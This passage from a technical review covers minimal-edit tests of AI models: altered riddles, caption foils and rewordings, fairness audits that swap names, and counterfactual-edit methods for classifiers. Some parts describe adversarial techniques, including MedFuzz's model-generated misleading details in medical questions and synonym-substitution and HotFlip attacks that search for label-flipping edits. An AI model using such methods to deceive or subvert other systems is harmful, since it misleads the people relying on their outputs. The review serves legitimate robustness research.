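| An assumption wrongly derived from earlier information | 13–15% |

Of these categories, distorting a clue is the closest to missing a changed word, but the categories don't separate mistakes caused by remembered solutions from other mistakes. Automated classification agreed with human classification only 71% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little.

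A more detailed prompt raised the accuracy of all five models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, or 7 to 15 of the 149 puzzles. It included instructions to read the puzzle twice, list the given facts, work step by step and check the answer, and not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions. Because the prompt combined these instructions, the result doesn't show whether closer reading, less reliance on memory or better checking caused the improvement.

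Altered medical cases can also test whether extra facts distract a model, rather than whether it responds to a change that matters. In *MedFuzz* (2024), one language model adds details to a medical exam question to mislead another, without changing the correct answer. In an ethics case about an unconscious patient, the added details included legal and financial problems and a history of domestic violence. GPT-3.5 Turbo then switched its answer from contacting another family member for consent to referring the case to a court, though the result for this case was not statistically strong.

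### Results from newer models

The models in these riddle and puzzle tests all date from early 2026 or before, and newer models have since replaced the best of them. There seem to be no published scores on either collection for the leading models of late 2026.

Fascendini and colleagues compare their look-alikes with drawings that resemble a famous optical illusion but contain lines of different lengths. Earlier vision-language models often reported an illusion anyway. More recently, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on images with a real 10% difference. Haiku without extended reasoning chose the larger side 77% of the time, while Haiku with reasoning and both versions of Sonnet did so at least 99% of the time.

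In the same study, the models gave the illusory answer on true illusions at most 13% of the time when asked for the physical fact. When asked how the figure appeared, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time, even though the prompt stated the true answer. Some of these answers may correctly describe how the figure looks to people.

### Why a model gives the old answer

A model that answers the familiar version may have made hardly any use of the changed word. It may have used the word, but not enough to overcome the remembered answer. Or it may have treated the word as the user's typing error and answered the question it took the user to mean. These explanations predict different results:

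| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The word had almost no effect | The probabilities of the old and new answers barely change when the word changes |
| Memory outweighed the word | The word makes the new answer more probable, but the old one still wins. The model solves the same altered puzzle with unfamiliar characters and wording |
| The model treated the word as a typing error | The mistake becomes rarer when the prompt says that the wording is deliberate. Likely slips cause it more often than unlikely ones |

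The deliberate-wording test needs a control, because an instruction saying that the wording is deliberate also draws the model's attention to the wording. Researchers could compare this instruction with one that only says to read carefully.

The riddle results show that the edits usually had some effect, since the models looked for a trick much less often in the look-alikes. The answer about the lions is also hard to explain as a missed word, because the model repeated the new number, three days, but kept the old conclusion. If it had assumed a typing error, it would more likely have written about three years.

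*When Context Misleads* (2026) adds indirect evidence that a model can process information and still go wrong. Context misled ten models trained partly or wholly on Dutch into treating incoherent texts as coherent, and words such as "again" played a key role. Simple classifiers could still extract information about coherence from the models' internal activity, so the information was present, but this doesn't show that the models used it when choosing their next words.

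One model's response to an altered puzzle is also direct evidence for the typing-error explanation. In the classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the version by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. The model clearly noticed the change, because it explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" before answering 3/4.

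*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced "the" with "doormat" in Qwen2.5-14B's own answer. The model responded similarly, suggesting that "doormat" was a mistake in the user's question.

ChatGPT also corrects a sentence more often when the error is a likely one. Cai and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which makes sense if the writer left out "to". ChatGPT replied as if the daughter had received the candle in 92% of such cases. It did so in 56% of cases for sentences such as "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", which makes sense if the writer added "to" by mistake. People show the same pattern, probably because leaving out a word is more common than adding one.

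### When assuming a typing error is reasonable

Suppose users send the original riddle $r$ times as often as they deliberately send a particular altered version, and a share $e$ of those who mean to send the original produce that altered version by accident. The probability that an altered riddle is a mistake is then

$$\frac{re}{1+re}.$$

Suppose one user in 1,000 who means to ask the original question types the altered one by mistake. If the original is 10,000 times as common as the altered version, the probability that a user who typed the altered version meant the original is 10/11, or about 91%. If the original is only 100 times as common, the probability is about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that answering the familiar question can be sensible when the original is very common. This is especially true of the ant puzzle, because picking one fixed direction at random makes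 little sense.

This defence is weaker for larger edits, since few people would type "divide by 2" when they meant "multiply by 4". One-word edits can't account for all the riddle errors. Even if the models had failed every time on the nine one-word pairs, those failures would explain only about 30 of the 49 percentage points they lost on look-alikes, so they must have failed at least a quarter of the time on the longer edits.

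Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational because most text that looks like a riddle does contain a trick. They reply that the models still did not check whether this question needed one. This criticism is fair when the literal answer is as easy as Monday following Sunday. It applies less well to a model that detects the change but treats it as a mistake. Such a model could state its assumption, as one did with the ants, but a test that grades only the final answer would still count the change as missed.

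## Single-word changes that should make no difference

A model can pass a foil test by lowering its score for every caption that looks edited. Foils can't expose this habit, because the right response to a foil is always to react. Exposing it takes edits that leave the correct answer as it was, such as replacing "sofa" with "couch". Together, the two kinds of edit have four possible outcomes:

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
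|---|---|---|
| **Meaning changes** | Correct (sensitivity) | Error (missed change) |
| **Meaning stays the same** | Error (oversensitivity) | Correct (invariance) |

A foil test covers only the first row. A model that reacts to every edit gets the first row all right and the second all wrong, while a model that ignores every edit does the reverse. For models that return scores, researchers usually check whether a reworded true caption still scores higher than the foil.

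### Equal on foils, different on rewordings

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, call a minimally edited caption that remains true a *hard positive*. These are real scores from three models for a photograph of brown grass:

| Caption | CLIP | CLIP trained on hard negatives | CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
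| "brown grass" (true) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (foil) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Both trained models score "brown" above "blue", so the foil doesn't distinguish the two models. But the model trained only on hard negatives gives "chestnut" the lowest score of all. It lowered its score for both replacements, and lowered it more for "chestnut", even though that replacement is true.

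The same difference appears across whole tests. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports that two versions of CLIP trained on hard negatives, DAC-SAM and TripletCLIP, both score 87.0% on SugarCrepe's replacement foils. A later test, SugarCrepe++, adds a reworded true caption to each of the same items and counts an item as correct only if both true captions score higher than the foil. On this test, DAC-SAM scores 52.4% and TripletCLIP 69.9%. DAC-SAM ranked the original caption above the foil but the rewording below it in about 35% of items, compared with about 17% for TripletCLIP.

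### Why training on foils can cause oversensitivity

Kamath and colleagues made about 56,000 hard positives for existing tests. For replacements, they wrote substitutes for 38 common attributes and relations. "Cutting board next to pan" became "cutting board near pan", while the foil was "cutting board far from pan". For swaps, they reversed the order of two phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat", while the foil had an open cat and a crouched door.

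On replacements, CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8% when the hard positive also had to score higher than the foil. The accuracy of DAC-LLM, another version trained on hard negatives, fell from 87.6% to 48.9%, so its lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. People scored 97% with or without the added requirement. Random scores would give 33% on the stricter test, because the foil has to score lowest of the three captions.

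Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If every edited caption is false, the model can succeed by detecting edits, without learning which ones change the meaning. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this explanation, at 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for foils and 0.131 for hard positives.

Kamath and colleagues also measured *brittleness*, the share of items in which a model scores one true caption above the foil and the other below it. On replacements, five of the seven existing models trained on hard negatives were more brittle than CLIP, and two were less brittle.

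Adding hard positives to the hard negatives in training raised accuracy slightly under the stricter rule, from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps. Invariance to one kind of edit didn't carry over to the other. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replacements, while one trained only on replacements scored 59.0%.

### SugarCrepe++

For *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) had the language model Mistral 7B write a second true caption for each of 4,757 SugarCrepe items. Another copy of the model checked that the meaning was the same, and two people corrected the remaining errors. One item has the true caption "A tractor and two boats beside the water", a foil with "far from" instead of "beside", and the rewording "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". Most rewordings change more than one word, so the dataset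 tests invariance more broadly than one-word edits do.

The second caption changed which model scored higher in some comparisons. On foils that swap two objects, XVLM scored higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe (64.9% vs. 59.2%) but lower on SugarCrepe++ (31.1% vs. 45.2%). People scored 100% on a sample of these items.

Dumpala and colleagues also ran a version without images, in which the two true captions must be more similar to each other than either is to the foil. CLIP's text encoder passed 19.7% of the swapped-object items, below the one third expected from random similarities. These foils reuse the original caption's words, so an encoder that mostly ignores word order will place the foil closer to the original than it places the reworded caption.

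In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) added the parts of their training method one at a time. Adding a foil improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding several true captions and a penalty for giving reordered sentences different vectors raised SugarCrepe++ scores substantially and lowered SugarCrepe scores slightly. Their best model scored 84.9% on SugarCrepe++ replacements and 75.1% on swaps.

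Foils aren't essential for this kind of progress. *No Hard Negatives Required* trained a smaller model to match images with short phrases such as "a red couch", and it scored 79.7% on replacements and 55.2% on swaps. In the same study, a generative model built on the SigLIP image encoder scored 86.9% on SugarCrepe's replacements but 76.5% on those in SugarCrepe++, so oversensitivity isn't confined to dual encoders.

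### Language-Guided Invariance Probing

SugarCrepe++ combines sensitivity and invariance in a single score. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measures them separately, using 40,000 MS-COCO images with five captions each.

A program looks in each caption for a word from short lists of 11 objects, 11 colours and 5 numbers, and replaces the first match with another word from the same list. It also makes up to six paraphrases of each caption. Some only add a phrase, such as "a photo of" or "in this image", while others use synonyms, the passive voice or a different word order. If $s(I,c)$ is the similarity of image $I$ and caption $c$, $c'$ a paraphrase and $c^{\dagger}$ a caption with a replaced word, the three measures are:

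- **Invariance error:** the average of $|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|$. Lower is better.
- **Sensitivity:** the average of $s(I,c)-s(I,c^{\dagger})$. Higher is better.
- **Positive rate:** pairwise accuracy, with the original caption against the one with the replaced word.

Lee tested nine dual encoders, including these six:

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
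| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |

SigLIP large did fairly well on paraphrases, which moved its scores only slightly more than they moved OpenCLIP's, but it was near chance on replaced words. OpenCLIP had the highest sensitivity, though its invariance error was twice that of EVA02-CLIP.

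These figures depend on how widely a model spreads its scores, so a model that gave every caption nearly the same score would have a very low invariance error. Dividing sensitivity by invariance error removes this advantage. The ratio is about 6 for EVA02-CLIP, 5 for OpenCLIP, 3 for CLIP and less than 1 for all the SigLIP models. For CLIP, this means a harmless paraphrase moves the score about a third as far as a wrong object, colour or number does.

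The SigLIP results need checking. SigLIP base ranked the correct caption above the foil in only 47% of Lee's object replacements, yet in *No Hard Negatives Required* the same type of model scored 95.3% on SugarCrepe's replaced objects. SigLIP 2 also led the dual encoders on CompoSET. Lee attributes the low scores to SigLIP's training method, which scores each image-caption pair independently, but SugarCrepe also involves ranking two captions, and SigLIP did well there. A technical error could also explain the low scores. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users who prepare SigLIP's text input separately must pad it to full length, as in training. Lee reports using each model's official preprocessing, so the cause remains unknown.

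Nobody checked the replacements by hand either. Some captions arguably stay true when the program lowers a number, which may partly explain why CLIP's positive rate was only 66% on numbers. The colour list also includes "orange", which FOIL-COCO replaced with "banana", producing birds that were "blue and banana". The simpler paraphrases make models look more stable than they would be with real users. EVA02-CLIP's invariance error was 0.004 on the simpler paraphrases and 0.009 on the more varied ones.

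### Rewording a search query

Small score changes matter more when a system ranks a large collection. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used seven CLIP-type models to search about one million video frames with 190 queries. They repeated each search with small edits to the query and compared the rankings. Their measure of *instability* runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common, and gives more weight to differences among the top results.

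Using synonyms, paraphrasing a query or cutting it down to its keywords strongly changed the rankings. Shuffling those keywords had less effect than removing the other words. Even adding a full stop changed the results. A model with a large language model as its text encoder handled paraphrases best but handled keyword queries poorly.

To find overreactions, Tran and Rossetto also compared instability with the distance an edit moves the query's vector. Their *brittleness index*, which differs from the brittleness measure of Kamath and colleagues, is

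$$\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance moved by the edit}}\right).$$

Suppose a full stop moves the vector by 1% of the average distance between queries and causes an instability of 0.2, while a synonym moves it by 25% and causes an instability of 0.5. The ratios of instability to movement inside the logarithm are then 20 and 2. The synonym changes the ranking more, but the full stop changes it more relative to how far it moves the vector. The real results had this pattern, with the highest index for trivial edits such as punctuation.

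Neither measure counts wrong results. If thousands of frames show a person on a bicycle, a rewording can replace the whole first page of results with equally good ones. Tran and Rossetto's findings show that wording affects what a user sees, but they don't show how often it makes a search worse.

### Synonym attacks

Researchers in text classification long studied oversensitivity through *synonym substitution attacks*. In a typical attack, a program finds the words that most influence a classifier, then tries synonyms until the label changes. TextAttack, a 2020 toolkit that Lee cites as an inspiration, collects such methods.

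An attack searches for the worst case, so it can succeed on most texts even if ordinary rewording rarely changes the label. Its success rate also depends on the quality of the synonyms. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are close in meaning, but changing "a cheap thriller" to "an inexpensive thriller" can turn an insult into a comment about price.

### Identity terms

Other tests swap words that, for reasons of fairness, should not change a model's output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) examines a classifier that estimates the probability that an online comment is toxic. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%.

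They defined a classifier as having *counterfactual token fairness* if it gives nearly the same output whichever identity term a text contains. For a text $x$ and classifier $f$, the gap is the average of $|f(x)-f(x')|$ over the versions $x'$ with a different identity term. They compared three remedies, using 35 terms in training and holding others back. The table shows the gaps for short, non-toxic comments.

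| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 98% | 2% |
| Replace every listed term with one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 61% | 61% |
| Add comments with exchanged terms to the training data | 0.127 | 0.087 | 82% | 11% |
| Penalise different outputs in training | 0.002 | 0.076 | 14% | 14% |

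The placeholder guarantees invariance, but the classifier now calls both harmless sentences toxic. A test of invariance therefore also needs a test of accuracy. The penalty worked much better on these two sentences but helped only modestly with terms it hadn't covered.

Changing one term can also leave a text inconsistent. Garg and colleagues give the example "Christians go to church". A sensible version about Jews would also have to change "church" to "temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method by exchanging several sensitive words at once.

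### Exchanged names

Changing a name allows a similar test of decisions about people. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that names suggesting different races led to substantially different callback rates. Since 2024, some studies of language models have found that the models favour women and minorities, while others have found that they penalise minority applicants.

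Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and medical emergencies. The profiles were identical except for names signalling race and gender. The models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. The first three rows compare names signalling Black and white job applicants.

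| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Rate of shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Position in a ranking of four | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Advantage of being listed first | +0.11 places | +0.03 to +0.18 |

Ratings slightly favour Black applicants, by 0.04 standard deviations. The interval for this difference excludes zero, but the study made 36 such comparisons, and about two intervals would exclude zero by chance even if names had no effect. No difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was larger than any effect of names on rankings, though not reliably so.

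When candidates had identical profiles, the models always ranked them as equal. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the models also ranked candidates as equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and usually described such requests as bias tests when asked. The ranking results in the table come from candidates of varying quality, which made the purpose less obvious. Even with these candidates, the study couldn't rule out small ranking effects in lending and medicine. It also used only 12 profiles in each field and mostly ran the models without extended reasoning.

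*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested leaned towards names associated with women, older people and white people, and towards popular names. The researchers describe their choice trials as contrived, and a name may matter more in such trials than in a detailed application.

An average near zero can also hide large changes in individual cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) swapped names in résumés, had GPT-4o-mini summarise them, and measured how subjective the summaries' wording was. For the pairs of groups with the most extreme changes, the average change was at most 0.002 in either direction. Ignoring direction, however, the average change was about 0.11, and one in twenty changes was about 0.6 or more. Extreme changes were only 3% to 6% more common between groups than between two names from the same group. Most of the variation therefore had little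 to do with race or gender, but it could still affect an individual applicant.

### When the word arguably should matter

All these tests assume that the tester knows which changes are irrelevant, an assumption that is open to dispute. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a toxicity classifier should treat them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Their penalty caused the classifier to miss 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't solve the problem, because the classifier still learned to treat the terms alike in all comments.

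In medicine, a name that suggests a different sex can reasonably change which diagnoses a model proposes, but it shouldn't change how urgently the model responds to the same emergency. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute, so an effect that looks racial may partly reflect assumptions about class. A model may also associate a surname with an elite university without favouring that surname in a later decision.

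Sometimes a changed word should affect the answer without changing it completely. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used language models to simulate survey respondents and changed only the gender, job role or education in each profile. Real groups can differ in their answers, so the study compared the shift in the model's answers with the difference between human groups.

Dividing the average shift by how much the shifts vary between respondents can make a trivial effect look large. If a model shifted every respondent's answer by almost exactly 0.1 points, this measure would be very large even if human answers typically varied by a whole point. The study therefore also divided the average shift by the spread of the human answers. Repeating the survey with 100 respondents and unchanged profiles gave an average effect of about 0.09 on the first measure, so some of the apparent effect is noise.

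## Finding the smallest edit that changes a classifier's output

The tests described so far start with an edit and measure how a model responds. Researchers can also start with a model's output and search for the smallest edit that changes it. If replacing "loved" with "hated" changes a film review's label from positive to negative, the classifier's output depended on the verb.

Finding the smallest edit that changes a particular classifier's output takes a search, because it is hard to predict which edits will work without testing them. Programs that make foils for images don't need this kind of search, because a foil only has to be false of its image.

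### The formal problem

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original text, $y'$ a target label other than $f(x)$, and $d$ a measure of distance such as word-level edit distance. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the problem as

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'.$$

If there are only two labels, the solution is the nearest text that $f$ labels differently, but with more labels it depends on which one the edit is meant to produce. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". Removing "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit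 explains why the answer was "the drawer" rather than the answer that the edit produces.

Checking every possible edit quickly becomes impossible. Take the invented ten-word review "The plot drags, but the acting is warm and funny", and suppose that a classifier labels it positive, knows 30,000 words and can check 1,000 texts a second. Replacing $k$ of $n$ words from a vocabulary of size $V$ gives about $\binom{n}{k}V^k$ texts:

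| Words replaced | Choices of position | Possible texts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 45 | 40.5 billion | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 120 | 3.2 quadrillion | about 100,000 years |

Insertions and deletions would add more texts to search. A shortlist of 30 plausible words per position cuts the three-word search to 3.2 million texts, which take less than an hour to check. But for a 57-word review, the same shortlist still leaves about 790 million texts, so a practical method also needs a way to choose which positions to edit.

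Classifiers of images allow a more direct approach. A program can adjust the pixels a little at a time in whichever direction makes the target label more probable. Words have no values in between, so a program can't move gradually from "warm" to "cold". Some methods get around this by working with the vectors that represent words inside a model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a family of methods that minimise the sum

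$$d(x,x')+\lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target label. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to reaching the label and less to staying close to the original.

### Flip rate, minimality and fluency

Researchers usually judge these edits by three measures. The *flip rate* is the share of edited texts that change the classifier's output:

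$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)\bigr].$$

With more than two labels, some studies count only edits that reach the target label. Many papers call this measure validity, which can be confusing because a valid foil is one that is false, whatever a model outputs.

*Minimality* is usually the edit distance divided by the length of the text. Replacing two words in the ten-word review gives a normalized distance of 0.2. *Normalized edit similarity* is 1 minus this distance, here 0.8.

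McAleese and Keane measure *fluency* as the median GPT-2 perplexity of the edited texts. Ross and colleagues instead hide each token in turn and measure how well a language model predicts it, then divide the edited text's result by the original's. A ratio near 1 means the edited text is about as predictable as the original.

Each of these measures is of little use without the others. A program that returned every text unchanged would have perfect similarity but a flip rate of zero. A program that replaced every positive review with the same well-written negative one would have good fluency and a flip rate near 100%, but its edits would not explain the classifier's decisions.

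### MiCE: masking and refilling influential words

MiCE, the method by Ross and colleagues, uses the classifier to decide where to edit and a second model, the *editor*, to write the new words. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill a gap with a phrase of any length. Training it takes two steps:

1. **Hiding influential words.** For each training text, a program calculates the gradient of the classifier's score for a label with respect to each token's vector. A large gradient means that a small change to the vector would change the score a lot. The program hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens, choosing those with the largest gradients.
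2. **Learning to refill them.** The editor receives the label and the remaining text, and learns to restore the missing words. In the process it learns which words go with which label.

MiCE then edits a new text in three steps:

1. **Changing the label.** The program hides influential words again, but gives the editor the target label instead of the original one. The editor writes 15 versions.
2. **Searching for the smallest gap.** A binary search over sizes from 0% to 55% looks for the smallest amount of hidden text that still allows a flip. It might start at 27.5%, then try about 14% if a version flipped the label or 41% if none did.
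3. **Repeating.** If nothing works, the program keeps the three versions that the classifier considers closest to the target label and edits those, for up to three rounds.

MiCE flipped the label of every film review in a sample of 5,000, changing an average of 17.3% of the words. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it flipped 91.5% and changed 33.1% of the words.

Giving the editor labels mainly makes its edits smaller. Without them, MiCE still flipped the classifier's label for 99.4% of the film reviews, but it changed 36.9% of the words. Finding an edit that flips the label is easy when there are many candidates, and the main difficulty is keeping the edit small.

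The search is also slow. After the first round, each round can require 180 candidate texts, and a single film review took about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. On 76 reviews where the human edit also flipped the classifier's output, people had changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words people had changed. This doesn't necessarily count against MiCE, since two people revising the same review for Kaushik and colleagues also made largely different changes.

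### CLOSS: scoring words by how well they combine

Two replacements may flip a label together when neither does so alone. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, designed their method, CLOSS, to find such combinations. It has three steps:

1. **Finding candidate words.** A program adjusts the vectors of the text's tokens to make the target label more probable, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values. After each of 30 adjustments, a language model converts the adjusted vectors back into likely words, and the program adds one new word per position to the shortlist.
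2. **Scoring the candidates.** The program uses gradients to pick the most influential positions. It then tries random combinations of replacements and records how far each combination $L$ moves the classifier's output towards the target. If $V(L)$ is this change, the score of a replacement $s$ is a simplified Shapley value,

$$\text{score}(s)=\text{average of }V(L)\text{ with }s\;-\;\text{average of }V(L)\text{ without }s,$$

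where all the combinations contain the same number of replacements.

3. **Building the edit.** A *beam search* starts with the original text and adds one replacement at a time, trying those with the highest scores first. At each stage it keeps the 15 most promising texts, and it stops as soon as one flips the label.

Suppose the program has two candidate replacements for "warm" and two for "funny" in the ten-word review. The table gives invented probabilities for the label "negative", which the classifier outputs when its probability is above 0.5.

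| | "funny" stays | "funny" becomes "dull" | "funny" becomes "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"warm" stays** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **"warm" becomes "cold"** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **"warm" becomes "stiff"** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No single replacement flips the label. A search that always took the best next step would start with "stiff" (0.30), add "dull" (0.45) and fail.

CLOSS scores each replacement by how it performs in pairs. The original probability of 0.10 cancels out, so the score of "cold" is the average of 0.80 and 0.40 minus the average of 0.45 and 0.35, which is 0.20. The score of "dull" is the average of 0.80 and 0.45 minus the average of 0.40 and 0.35, which is 0.25. "Stiff" scores −0.20 and "odd" scores −0.25. With these scores, even a search that kept only one text at each stage would try "dull" first and then "cold", reach 0.80 and succeed.

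Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on short film reviews, allowing it to change at most 15% of the tokens. With a RoBERTa classifier, it failed to change the output for 4.2% of reviews and changed 3.1% of tokens on average, or about two words in a typical review. Without the Shapley scores, it failed for 9.4% of reviews and changed 5.7% of tokens.

Skipping the vector adjustment raised the failure rate to 7.3% but lowered perplexity from 72.4 to 63.3. Pope and Fern suggest that the adjusted vectors may not correspond to any natural text, which would make the resulting words less natural.

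CLOSS also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. It can replace words but not insert or delete them.

### Polyjuice and prompting: editing without the classifier

A language model can also write the edits without any information from the classifier. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can choose one of eight types of edit, called *control codes*. For "A dog is embraced by the woman", the results include:

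| Control code | Edited sentence |
|---|---|
| Negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| Quantifier | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| Lexical (one word or noun phrase) | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| Insert | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| Restructure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

The other codes swap phrases, replace a short phrase, or delete one. The user can also use a blank to mark where the edit should go. Polyjuice discards a result if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original sentence.

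To explain a classifier with Polyjuice, researchers generate many edits and then select those that change the classifier's output. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how well this explains the classifier, since the classifier is used only to filter the edits, not to generate them. Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label either, so people still have to label its edits when it is used to make training data, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. Wu and colleagues report a median labelling time of 10 seconds per edited inference pair, while writing one from scratch takes about two minutes.

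Newer language models need no special training to make such edits. FIZLE, a 2024 method, has two versions. The "naive" version instructs a model to change the text's label with as few edits as possible. The "guided" version has the model first list the words that matter most to the label, then edit as few of them as it can. A language model can also edit its own inputs, which tests whether it can predict its own answers.

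### Comparing five methods

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on the same BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. SST-2 consists of short sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the label shows whether the sentence contains the answer.

The fifth method, HotFlip, was originally designed to create adversarial examples. It uses gradients to estimate which words would change the output most, whether or not they make sense in the sentence. McAleese and Keane ran CLOSS without adjusting the vectors and ran both versions of FIZLE with GPT-4 Turbo. Higher flip rate and similarity are better, as is lower perplexity.

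| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

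CLOSS had the highest flip rate on both datasets, but language models produced more fluent edits. Polyjuice's low perplexity on SST-2 is less impressive because it rewrote much of each sentence, with a similarity of only 0.53, and could replace unusual wording with more predictable wording.

FIZLE flipped most film reviews but fewer than half of the QNLI pairs. McAleese and Keane conclude that on some tasks, a method needs the classifier's gradients to identify which words matter. Classifier errors may also contribute. Pope and Fern found that their QNLI classifiers relied heavily on words shared by the question and the sentence. If GPT-4 Turbo removed the answer but left the shared words, the correct label would change but the classifier's output might not. The edit would then be recorded as a failure even though it had changed the correct label.

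### iFlip: learning from failed attempts

The editor in FIZLE gets one attempt and never finds out whether it worked. iFlip, introduced in January 2026, returns failed edits to the editor for another try. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a loop with three steps:

1. A language model edits the text to fit the target label.
2. The classifier labels the result. If it gives the target label, the loop stops.
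3. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its current label, a list of the words that most influenced it, a written critique by the language model, or a combination of these. Unlike CLOSS, feedback that uses only confidence or written critiques doesn't require access to the classifier's gradients.

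The researchers tested three open models as editors, with BERT as the classifier. The table shows results for the largest editor, Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the flip rate, with the similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts in brackets. This similarity is measured by comparing the texts' vectors. AG News is a collection of news articles on four topics, and SNLI is the inference dataset that Kaushik and colleagues edited.

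| Method | Film reviews | AG News | SNLI, edited premise | SNLI, edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 0.89 (0.87) | 0.53 (0.69) | 0.31 (0.85) | 0.27 (0.94) |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.42 (0.71) | 0.40 (0.90) | 0.53 (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.92 (0.79) | 0.64 (0.46) | 0.37 (0.82) | 0.42 (0.90) |
| iFlip, written critique | 1.00 (0.90) | 0.90 (0.53) | 0.57 (0.82) | 0.68 (0.86) |

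CGG shows the editor which words matter but allows only one attempt. Causal What-Ifs makes several attempts without outside feedback and keeps editing after succeeding.

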